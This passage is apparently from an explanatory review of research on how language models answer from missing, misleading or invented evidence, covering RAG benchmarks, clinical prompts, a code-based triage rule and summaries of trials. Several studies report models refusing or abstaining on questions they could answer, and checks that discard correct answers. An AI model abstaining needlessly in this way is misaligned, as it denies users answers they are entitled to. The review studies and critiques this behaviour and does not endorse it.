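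The test also leaves almost no room to detect a better model or prompt when Haiku is the judge, because Haiku handled 99% of the parts correctly with the bounded prompt. Mohammadi suggests harder cases, such as questions whose answers combine two pieces of the material. Haiku's same answers score 90% with the Sonnet judge, and nearly all the errors are claims added to covered parts. More cases built around qualified statements, such as "most programmes require 6.5", would therefore also make the test harder, provided that several people first agreed on which answers are too strong.

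## Missing evidence and misleading evidence

The reference material in Mohammadi's pilot on partly covered questions had gaps, but no deliberate errors. Products that use retrieval-augmented generation have to handle both gaps and errors. They search a collection of documents for passages related to a question and put them in the model's prompt. The search ranks passages by relevance, so it may return passages that lack the answer or that state a wrong one fluently. A bounded prompt should make the model withhold an answer when the passages don't contain one. The right response to a false passage is less obvious, because the prompt tells the model to rely on the passages.

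### The same questions with four sets of passages

Setiawan studied missing and misleading evidence separately with GRAB-RAG, a benchmark released in August 2026. It pairs each question with four different sets of five passages.

| Evidence | The five passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Passages that support the right answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Supporting passages in three places, related passages without the answer in two | Answer |
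| Missing | Five related passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One supporting passage with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and four related passages without the answer | Abstain |

Half of the 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough to answer them, and half come from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two passages. One question is about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The genuine passage identifies the singer as Tami Lynn and includes where and when she was born. The misleading version replaces her name with Anne Archer's and keeps the other details.

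A program made these edits by swapping a name for another of the same type or by changing a date or number. It found a clean edit for 532 questions, and the comparisons between missing and misleading evidence use only those. Setiawan read 200 of the edited passages and judged that 26 made no sense. The results were almost the same on the passages that made sense.

The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Setiawan used compressed versions that run on one consumer graphics card.

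### Three prompts and two measures

All three single-pass prompts tell the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context". They differ in what they add:

- The context-only prompt adds no rule about abstaining.
- The abstention prompt tells the model to abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information.
- The reasoning prompt asks the model to work through whether the context is sufficient and then decide.

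None of these is an open prompt, and even the context-only prompt mentions abstention. Every prompt requires a reply in a fixed format, with fields for a decision, an answer, a confidence figure and brief reasoning, and lists "answer" and "abstain" as the two possible decisions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an explicit rule to a prompt that already offers abstention as an option.

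Setiawan's two measures are close to the error rates for unsupported claims and unnecessary withholding. Hallucination when should abstain (HwSA) is the share of questions with missing or misleading evidence that the model answers. False abstention cost (FAC) is the share of questions the model abstains on, among those it is known to be able to answer.

A model counts as able to answer a question if it answered correctly with supportive passages and the abstention prompt. The abstention prompt therefore has a perfect FAC of 0% on supportive passages by definition, and its downside there appears only in the share of questions the model answers.

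HwSA counts every answer as a failure, even a correct one from memory. The word "hallucination" doesn't fit misleading evidence well, because a model that names Anne Archer has read the passage accurately.

### Results for missing and misleading evidence

The table averages the three models and two datasets. The figures for missing evidence are averages of Setiawan's separate results.

| Prompt | Answers with missing evidence | Answers with misleading evidence | Answers with supportive evidence | FAC with degraded evidence |
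|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-only | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Abstention | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |

When evidence was missing, the abstention rule cut the share of questions answered to 1% or less for every model and dataset. The reduction was usually small, because the models already answered fewer than 4% of these questions under the context-only prompt, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%. The visible "abstain" option may explain much of the low answer rate under the context-only prompt. Running that prompt without the option would show how much.

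When the evidence was misleading, the models answered roughly two in five questions despite being told to abstain if the context was insufficient. Of these answers, 63% gave the planted name or date, only 3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

The averages combine very different results:

| Model and dataset | Answers with misleading evidence (context-only, abstention, reasoning) | Answers with supportive evidence (context-only, abstention) |
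|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 81.7%, 43.1%, 25.7% | 89.0%, 56.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 30.9%, 13.6%, 6.7% | 85.4%, 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 82.7%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 94.4%, 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 47.0%, 27.9%, 30.9% | 97.2%, 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 79.2%, 71.3%, 70.3% | 92.0%, 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 27.9%, 19.4%, 18.8% | 92.2%, 87.0% |

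Phi-4-mini seems to resist misleading passages best, but it also stopped answering many questions with good evidence. It accounts for about three-quarters of the overall fall from 91.7% to 79.3%. On Natural Questions, the abstention rule made it do 33 points worse with supportive passages and 39 points better with misleading ones, which looks more like general caution than an ability to spot false passages. For Llama and Qwen together, the rule reduced answers by 11 points when passages were misleading and by 5 when they were supportive.

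Some of the withheld answers were wrong. In 378 cases, a model answered a supported question under the context-only prompt but abstained under the abstention prompt. Setiawan counts an answer as correct only if it matches a listed answer exactly, apart from details such as capitalization and punctuation. By that standard, 173 of the original answers were correct and 205 were wrong. But 134 of the 205 shared at least one word with a listed answer, and a human reader would probably accept some of those. The share of withheld answers that were correct is therefore between 46% and 81%.

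### Why the reasoning step added so little

The reasoning prompt lowered the average from 41.6% to 37.8%, but all of the improvement came from Phi-4-mini. For Llama and Qwen, the average went from 48.2% to 48.6%. False abstentions with degraded evidence also rose. Setiawan concludes that reasoning about sufficiency mostly makes models abstain more and doesn't help them detect misleading passages.

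The experiment may not have tested reasoning at all. Setiawan used software that forces each reply to contain the fields in a fixed order, and its published rules, which apply to all the prompts, put the decision first and the reasoning last. A model given the reasoning prompt therefore had to choose "answer" or "abstain" before writing any analysis, so the analysis could not affect the choice. Moving the reasoning field to the front and rerunning the 532 questions would be an easy way to test whether the order matters.

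Setiawan's explanation of the failure doesn't depend on this point. The abstention rule tells the model to check whether the context contains enough information to answer the question, and a passage that says Anne Archer sang the song does contain enough. The model is therefore following its instructions when it answers. To check whether the passage is correct, the model would need something to compare it with, and the other four passages don't mention the singer.

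The difference between the two datasets fits this explanation. Averaged over the three prompts, the models answered 67% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions and 25% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a false name in HotpotQA often breaks the chain of facts that leads to the answer, and the model may notice that the passages don't fit together. The study's design suggests a simpler reason, since HotpotQA questions need two supporting passages but the misleading set contains only one, with an error in it. In many of these cases the evidence is insufficient as well as wrong, and the models may have noticed only that some was missing. If so, the Natural Questions figures better show how models handle false evidence that looks complete.

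Telling a model to use only the passages also discourages it from using what it knows to catch an error. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on 37 simple questions about well-known subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. The model answered 83.7% correctly when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge. It abstained every time when it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them. When a program had inserted a falsehood into all three retrieved passages, the model answered wrongly or abstained on 72% of the questions it had previously got right. This is a small study of one model, but it shows that an instruction can completely stop a model from using its own knowledge.

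In GRAB-RAG, letting the models use their memory would have helped less, because without passages they could answer only 12% of the questions used for misleading evidence.

### Is abstaining the right response to a false passage?

A person who had only the five passages and was told to use nothing else would also say that Anne Archer sang the song. Setiawan scores this as a failure. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, interpret such an instruction the opposite way. Their prompt tells the model to answer only from passages that apply to the question, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable passages are missing or in conflict. They say that when the only passage is false, following this prompt means giving the false answer.

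They tested six openly available models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions with an "insufficient information" option. They used both false passages and true passages about the wrong thing. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage in January 2015 when the passage gives the figure for January 2016. The table shows how often the models gave the response that the instruction calls for, with and without the instruction. Every row except the one for a correct passage alone covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without any passages.

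| Passages supplied | Response the instruction calls for | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or subject | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | Give the false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct | Give the correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Correct and false together | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction worked well on passages about the wrong year or place, because the mismatch is visible in the text, but it hardly changed how often a false passage misled the models. These results make Setiawan's distinction between sufficient and correct evidence a little more precise. An instruction can help with errors that a careful reader could find by comparing the question with the passages, but not with those that only an outside source would reveal.

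A conflict between two passages is also visible, but the models handled it very differently. With the instruction, Gemma-3-12B abstained in 99.4% of these cases and Qwen3-32B in 7.2%. Without the instruction, the models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did.

When the passage was right, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3% with the longer instruction. Oddly, the models abstained on only 0.8% of these questions, and the rest of their errors were wrong choices. Most of the drop came from the two smaller Qwen models. Wang and colleagues changed several rules at once, so they can't say which one caused it, but the result shows that a longer instruction can produce ordinary mistakes as well as caution.

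Neither experiment allows for a third response: giving the answer and saying where it comes from. "The supplied passage credits Anne Archer" is a true statement about the evidence, and the reader can see from it what to check. GRAB-RAG would count it as a failure because the model answered. In an explanation that someone will read, this response seems better than abstaining or stating the name as fact, although it only helps readers who can look at another source.

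### Comparing the passages with the model's memory

Setiawan also tested two checks that run the model again on the same question, without any passages, and compare the new answer with the one from the abstention prompt. If the model abstains in this second run or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the check keeps the original answer.

In the conflict check, the model abstains if its two answers differ. The comparison uses a standard word-overlap score:

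F1 = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in one answer + words in the other)

Two answers count as matching if their F1 is at least 0.8. "16 March 2017" and "March 2017" just pass, since 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8. "NBC" and "National Broadcasting Company" score 0 and count as a conflict, although they mean the same thing.

The inference check uses a separate model trained to detect when one text contradicts another. It compares each passage with the answer from memory, and the system abstains if the model finds even one contradiction.

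| Method | Answers with misleading evidence | Answers with supportive evidence | FAC, supportive | FAC, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompt alone | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) | 8.7% |
| With conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| With inference check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Both checks cut answers to questions with misleading evidence by about two-thirds, but they also discarded many correct answers. With supportive passages, the conflict check discarded half of the model's correct answers, and the inference check discarded 31%. The conflict check cut the total number of answers by 58% with supportive evidence and 68% with misleading evidence, so it was only a little better than abstaining at random. Even with the F1 threshold lowered to 0.2, the models still answered fewer than half of the supported questions, so strict word matching isn't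 the main problem.

The main problem is that the checks rely on the models' memory. Without passages, the models were usually wrong, but when they did answer they reported an average confidence of 91.4, so the confidence cut-off filtered out very little. A confident wrong guess could then overrule a correct passage. When the guess agrees with a false passage, the checks detect no conflict. They also do little for a model that rarely answers from memory. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions without passages, and both checks lowered the rate at which it answered misleading questions only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

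To confirm this, Setiawan ran Llama on Natural Questions and gave the inference check the correct answer to compare with. With supportive passages, the share of correct answers it discarded fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the rate of answers to misleading questions barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. This is only a diagnosis, because no real system has the correct answer in advance. With degraded passages, the check still discarded 58.3% of the correct answers, possibly because it treats some merely related passages as contradictions.

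Setiawan doesn't recommend using either check in products, and suggests looking for a signal outside the model, such as a second, independent search. This would take more resources than adding a sentence to a prompt, but it could supply information the prompt lacks.

### Gaps that are harder to notice

An abstention rule does not always keep the answer rate near zero when evidence is missing. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The models also refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose answers were in the documents. Phi-4, which performed best on insufficient evidence, refused 18.3% of these answerable questions.

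Many of the gaps in this test are small. One example asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. The passages name him as Bong Joon-ho and mention an award for the film, and only the passage with his birth year is missing. GRAB-RAG, by contrast, removes all the supporting passages. The two experiments also used different models and reply formats, and GRAB-RAG's explicit decision field may have made abstaining easier. Chen and colleagues didn't run the models without the instruction, so their figures show how often the instruction fails but not how much it helps.

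Asking a model to look for missing evidence might help it catch more of these gaps. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o on the simpler task of judging whether a set of facts supports a statement. The basic prompt told the model to decide based solely on the evidence. A structured prompt asked it to check the evidence for relevance, completeness and repetition, and a step-by-step prompt asked what information the statement needed, what the evidence provided and what was missing. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged correctly with each prompt, in that order.

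| Source of the statements | Incomplete evidence | Adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 34.4%, 62.9%, 57.4% | 97.4%, 88.2%, 88.8% |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 85.3%, 96.8%, 90.9% | 68.4%, 49.8%, 53.0% |
| HotpotQA | 74.8%, 87.4%, 79.6% | 82.2%, 79.4%, 78.4% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 84.2%, 90.8%, 88.0% | 48.0%, 44.6%, 51.4% |

With both longer prompts, models found more gaps in all four sources. They also rejected adequate evidence more often, except with the step-by-step prompt on MuSiQue, which reduced these rejections. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may lead to overthinking.

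The low scores for science statements are partly due to a strict standard. For example, the full evidence for the statement that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer includes the fact that a hemisphere is a kind of place. A model that accepts the statement without that fact has filled a gap from its own knowledge, as any sensible reader would. But Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet were wrong to judge the statement supported when the only evidence left was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.

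Whether the structured prompt is worth using depends on how often the evidence is incomplete. On the WiCE claims, it gained 11.5 points on incomplete evidence and lost 18.6 on adequate evidence. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the prompt helps overall only when more than about 62% of the evidence sets are incomplete. For the science statements, the threshold is about 24%.

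## Clinical tasks with invented or missing details

A model that had only GRAB-RAG's passages could not have known that Anne Archer didn't sing the song. Some false details are easier to catch because they name things that don't exist. If a patient's notes mention a high "serum neurostatin", a model with medical knowledge could notice that no such blood test exists. Clinical notes also leave out many findings that a doctor would want to know. Researchers have tried to handle both invented details and missing findings with prompt instructions, and one has moved the rule for missing findings out of the prompt and into program code.

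### One invented term in a patient's notes

In an experiment published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote fictional patient scenarios that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. They ran the scenarios once with no guidance and once with a one-line caution, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* reports that the experiment used 300 scenarios and six models.

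Invented terms make scoring much simpler. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used them in 45 of 100 orthodontics questions. They explain that any substantive elaboration on something that doesn't exist is unsupported by design. A grader doesn't have to decide how far the notes support a claim about what neurostatin does, because nothing could support it.

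The caution reminded the model that the information it received might be inaccurate. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* quotes the researchers as saying that it also told the model to "use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty" instead of speculating. The instruction to acknowledge uncertainty resembles a bounded prompt, but the caution also tells the model to doubt the supplied material, which is almost the reverse of what a bounded prompt does. With an ordinary bounded prompt, a model could repeat that the patient's neurostatin was high and stay within the evidence. It would make an unsupported claim only when it explained what the result meant.

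The table shows how often the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail. The average comes from EMARKETER and the GPT-4o figures from Medical Economics (2025). The GPT-5 figures come from *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025).

| Model | No caution | With caution | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | −33% |
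| GPT-4o, one of the six | 53% | 23% | −57% |
| GPT-5, tested later | 65% | 7.67% | −88% |

Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the average drop, which was a third. If all six models count equally, the five other than GPT-4o accepted the invented detail in about 48% of scenarios with the reminder, down from about 69% without it. Without the reminder, the models' rates ranged from about 50% to 83%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) did worst.

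GPT-5 accepted more invented details than GPT-4o without a caution and far fewer with one, assuming the two tests used similar wording. GPT-5-nano showed the same pattern in the sensor-data audit. One explanation is that GPT-5 can usually recognize an unfamiliar term but defers to the user unless cautioned. If so, the caution makes the model use knowledge it already has, and would do little for a model that knows less medicine.

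It is less clear how much this matters in a clinic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, classes the experiment as not mimicking real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. The problem also occurs by accident, since real notes contain misspelled drug names and misremembered diagnoses. But a more ordinary error is a real detail about the wrong person, such as a penicillin allergy copied from another patient's file. Penicillin allergies are common, so medical knowledge can't expose that error, and a model that followed the caution perfectly would still accept it.

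The acceptance rates also don't show whether warning a model that its information may be wrong makes it doubt real but obscure tests. Running the same scenarios with rare, genuine terms in place of the invented ones would measure this.

Most other research on reducing false medical output has studied methods other than cautionary prompts. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies from 2019 to April 2025 and sorted the remedies into seven categories, none of which is a plain cautionary prompt. It reports that systems that retrieve documents reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%. The average reduction from the one-line caution falls within that range, but the tests differ too much to rank the two methods. Reminders also leave a large share of failures on another clinical task, resisting unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices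 in a clinical AI study* (Market Business News) describes a study of 20 models in which reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%.

### Telling a model that details may be missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and added warnings about incomplete information. The questions and answer options stayed the same, and each model had to give an answer and a confidence figure. There were four conditions:

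- C0 added nothing.
- C1 added "Some clinical details may be incomplete."
- C2 warned of ambiguous or partly missing information and asked the model to consider its uncertainty before answering.
- C3 stated that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and asked for a cautious answer if the model was uncertain.

The next table compares C0 with C3. A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80%, and the rate is the share of all 500 questions answered with a confident error.

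| Model | Correct answers | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% to 83.6% | 80.9% to 79.8% | 3.4% to 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% to 80.4% | 90.9% to 89.5% | 18.0% to 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% to 68.2% | 90.1% to 86.0% | 24.8% to 16.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% to 75.0% | 90.8% to 89.5% | 22.2% to 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% to 49.6% | 98.7% to 97.1% | 49.8% to 49.2% |

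Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the warnings did not meaningfully reduce confidence. The averages support this, but the last column shows that confident errors fell. GPT-4o-mini made 124 confident errors without a warning and 81 with the strongest one. Although it gave slightly more wrong answers overall with that warning, the share it stated confidently fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4o's confident errors fell from 90 to 65, and the mildest warning, C1, produced most of that drop. The gain could be smaller than it looks, because confidence in some of these answers may only have moved from just above 80% to just below it.

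It is also debatable whether the models should have become less confident. The exam questions were complete, and adding a sentence about missing details didn't remove any. A model that recognized this would have been right to ignore the warning. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had also deleted facts from some of the questions, because a useful warning would lower confidence on those questions but not on the complete ones.

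### Removing the right answer

In their other test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted this as the right choice. Every model chose it less than 40% of the time.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 86.3% |
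| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 69.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% | 97.0% |

The paper gives LLaMA's rate of wrong choices as 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of confident errors, so one of these figures can't be right. Subtracting LLaMA's abstention rate from 100% gives 84.4%, which would be consistent with the other figures.

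GPT-5 does poorly in the first column and best in the second. It picked one of the remaining wrong options 80.8% of the time, but it was confident in fewer than a quarter of those choices, whereas GPT-4o was confident in more than two-thirds. GPT-5's average confidence was also about 12 points lower than on the unaltered questions, while LLaMA and Mistral became more confident after the right answer was removed. GPT-5's lower confidence suggests that it detected a problem but chose an option anyway. Users would not see that lower confidence if a product showed them only the chosen option.

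The test has a flaw that may explain much of this. Removing an answer option doesn't remove information from the question. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and offers vitamin A, vitamin B12, vitamin D and "insufficient information". The question contains everything needed to answer it, but the answer, vitamin C, isn't listed, so strictly speaking all four options are wrong. A person taking the exam would probably guess that the examiner wanted the last one, but a model that doesn't guess this has not failed to notice missing evidence.

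GPT-5 answered about 83% of the original questions correctly, so it would often have been able to detect that the right answer was missing and that the information was sufficient. This could be why it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. Rerunning the 500 questions with "none of the above" as the last option would show how much of the low abstention rate comes from the current wording of that option.

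The paper also concludes that warnings in the prompt don't fix the problem, but it tabulates only one result per model for this test, not separate results for C0 to C3. None of these four conditions includes a rule for when to abstain. In GRAB-RAG, where the prompt had an explicit abstention rule, small models answered almost no questions whose evidence was missing. "Answer cautiously" doesn't define caution, and with a forced choice it could reasonably mean picking the least bad option.

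### Treating missing as normal

Hospitals use short formulas to sort patients by risk. The HEART score, for chest pain, gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood test for heart damage. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. If the notes don't mention troponin, someone has to decide what to enter. MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of language models on such formulas, treats anything the notes don't mention as absent or normal, which usually means 0 points.

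Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, took this decision away from the language model. The model only reads the notes and marks each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quote as evidence. A program checks that the quote really appears in the notes and changes the input to unknown if it doesn't. The program then calculates the range of possible totals:

lowest total = documented points + the fewest points the unknown inputs could add

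highest total = documented points + the most points the unknown inputs could add

If both totals fall in the same risk category, the unknown inputs can't change the decision, so the program doesn't ask the clinician about them. Otherwise it asks about one that could change the decision. The table applies this rule to a patient whose only unknown input is troponin. Vera Zúñiga gives the first two cases, and the other two follow from the rule.

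| Documented points | Possible totals | Possible risk | Ask about troponin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | Low | No |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | Low or moderate | Yes |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | Moderate | No |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | Moderate or high | Yes |

Treating the missing test result as normal would give the patient in the second row a total of 2, which is low risk. If the test then came back very high, the correct total would be 4, which is moderate risk. Placing a patient in too low a risk category is called under-triage.

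When several details are unknown, the program requests one at a time and recalculates after each answer. For example, if a patient has 2 documented points and both the troponin and the heart tracing are unknown, the total could be anything from 2 to 6, so the program requests the troponin result. If that result adds 2 points, the total must be between 4 and 6, and the tracing can no longer change the risk category. If it adds 0, the total could still be 2 to 4, so the program also requests the tracing result. The rule covers only the risk category, and a doctor may want a troponin result for other reasons even when it can't change the category.

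### How the bounds rule performed

Vera Zúñiga tested the rule on 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, 200 for each of six formulas. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes from fact sheets, leaving out some inputs so that half of the notes didn't contain enough information to determine the risk category. A simulated clinician answered the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes for the first three methods in the table. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5 had access to the calculator and handled everything, including deciding when to stop asking questions.

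| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Answered too early | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every unknown | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Bounds rule | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5.5 decides | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The bounds rule was as accurate as asking every question but needed only about half as many. Treating missing findings as normal under-triaged roughly one patient in twelve. In 40% of cases, it gave an answer before the known facts determined the category. Most of these unsupported answers were right because most unmentioned findings were normal. The wrong ones nearly always underestimated the risk, since a normal finding usually adds no points.

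The harm from treating missing inputs as normal grows with the number of gaps. In a separate run with perfect reading of the notes, Vera Zúñiga left out 10%, 30% and then 50% of the inputs and weighted the cases by how often the gaps left the category open. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 89.9% and then 82.4% when missing inputs were treated as normal, but stayed above 99% with the bounds rule.

Haiku on its own still occasionally recorded an undocumented finding as absent, at a rate of 0.022 times per case, or about 26 times in the whole test. The notes left out about 1.74 inputs per case, so this happened with roughly one missing input in 80. The program can't catch all such errors by checking quotes. For example, a model could cite "no other complaints" as evidence that a patient hadn't coughed up blood. The quote would be genuine, but the conclusion would go beyond what it supports.

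Qwen3.5-9B, a small model running on a laptop, made a safer kind of mistake. It marked as unknown 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out, so the program asked about them when they mattered. This raised the questions per case from 0.92 to 1.23, and 99.8% of the categories were correct.

Accuracy alone was misleading when Vera Zúñiga made the simulated clinician less reliable, unable to answer 10% of questions and wrong on another 5%. Treating missing details as normal then had the highest accuracy of the four methods, at 88.0%, compared with 87.0% for the bounds rule. It rarely asked questions, so it rarely met one the clinician couldn't answer, and the scoring counted every abstention as an error. But it under-triaged 8.4% of patients, compared with 0.3% for the bounds rule. For the triage comparison, Vera Zúñiga assigned the highest risk still possible when the bounds rule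 couldn't settle a case. This is the safer direction, but it placed around one patient in ten too high, which would add noticeable work in a busy emergency department.

These notes were cleaner than real ones, and a Claude model wrote them for other Claude models to read. A small comparison with notes by Qwen suggested that using Claude's notes raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Real notes also have more gaps. Among 584 published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in 52%, but in only 13% for HEART. The figure was 90% for PERC, a checklist used to rule out a blood clot in the lung, probably because a single failed item settles the result.

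Treating missing details as normal gave the benchmark's category for 69% of these reports and 22% of those for HEART. The HEART figure partly reflects reading errors, since Haiku agreed with the benchmark's annotations on only 73% of the HEART inputs. Reading errors also affect the bounds rule. In 7% of the reports, the benchmark's answer lay outside the range the program calculated from Haiku's reading, so the program could have given a definite but wrong answer.

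### What each design left to the model

| Design | Left to the model | Left to code |
|---|---|---|
| Invented term with a caution | Recognising that the term is false and saying so | Nothing |
| Exam questions with warnings | Judging whether information is missing, choosing an option and stating confidence | Nothing |
| Bounds rule | Reading the notes and marking each input as present, absent or unknown | Checking quotes, calculating the range and choosing what to ask |

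The comparison behind the 8.5% figure was between two rules for missing data, both applied by the program, so it doesn't test whether code handles missing data better than prompts do. The rule that treated missing data as normal did harm because it was a bad rule. Putting a missing-data rule into code makes it consistent, which helps only if the rule is right.

Opus 5.5's results are better evidence because the model had to decide for itself when the facts were sufficient. With a reliable clinician, it was as accurate as the program and answered too early in only about two of 1,200 cases, though 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. With the unreliable clinician, it answered too early in 2.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 83.5%, below the program's 87.0%. But on notes written in a hurried, messy style, it was more accurate (99.8%) than the bounds rule with Haiku (98.6%).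 Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim that the program is more accurate than a capable model. The program's main advantages are that it can't stop until its own calculation shows that the facts are sufficient, that anyone can check its reasoning, and that it works with a small model.

A system can also enforce the same rule with both methods. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a bedside monitor that uses a language model to write short summaries of a patient's readings. The prompt supplies every number the summary should need and tells the model to add nothing else. A program then rejects any summary containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The designers point out that this limits fabrication but not misinterpretation, so a summary that said a falling heart rate was rising could still pass if its numbers were correct.

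Code could also do part of the invented-term test, for example by looking up each test name in a medical dictionary. "Serum neurostatin" would fail the lookup, but a new or misspelled test might fail too. The bounds rule needs a formula and a complete list of inputs, and the explanations in the sensor-data audit have neither. A program could reliably mark a student's activity reading as missing, but it has no formula for calculating why the student slept badly.

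## Summaries of research: claims made too broad or too weak

A summary of a medical trial can claim too much just by leaving out who took part, how long the trial lasted or what the researchers compared the treatment with. For example, one trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote the broad version in this table, and the other two versions are invented.

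| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Too broad | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control" in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
| Within the evidence | In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
| Too weak | The evidence is insufficient to say whether dulaglutide controls blood sugar in young people, because the trial lasted only 26 weeks. |

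Researchers have tried to prevent such errors by asking models to be accurate and by using a coded rule for rating evidence. The request made most models' summaries broader, and the rule made almost every claim too weak.

### Coding 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Four models were older (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2), and six were in wide use in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek). Most of the summaries were of abstracts, 100 from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summaries were of full medical articles.

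The researchers coded a text as generalised if it stated a result in at least one of these ways:

- As a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- In the present tense, such as "is associated" where a restricted claim would have "was associated".
- As a recommendation, such as advice to prescribe a treatment.

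Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralisation when a summary made a broad claim that the original text did not. They used the original as the standard, which is reasonable when someone has asked only for a summary of it, and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not. Summaries of the general science abstracts could hardly generalise more often than the originals, since 88 of the 100 abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo generalised in 88 of its summaries of the science abstracts, and GPT-4 Turbo in 91. Nearly all of the net increase for these two models therefore came from medicine, where journals often prefer the past tense.

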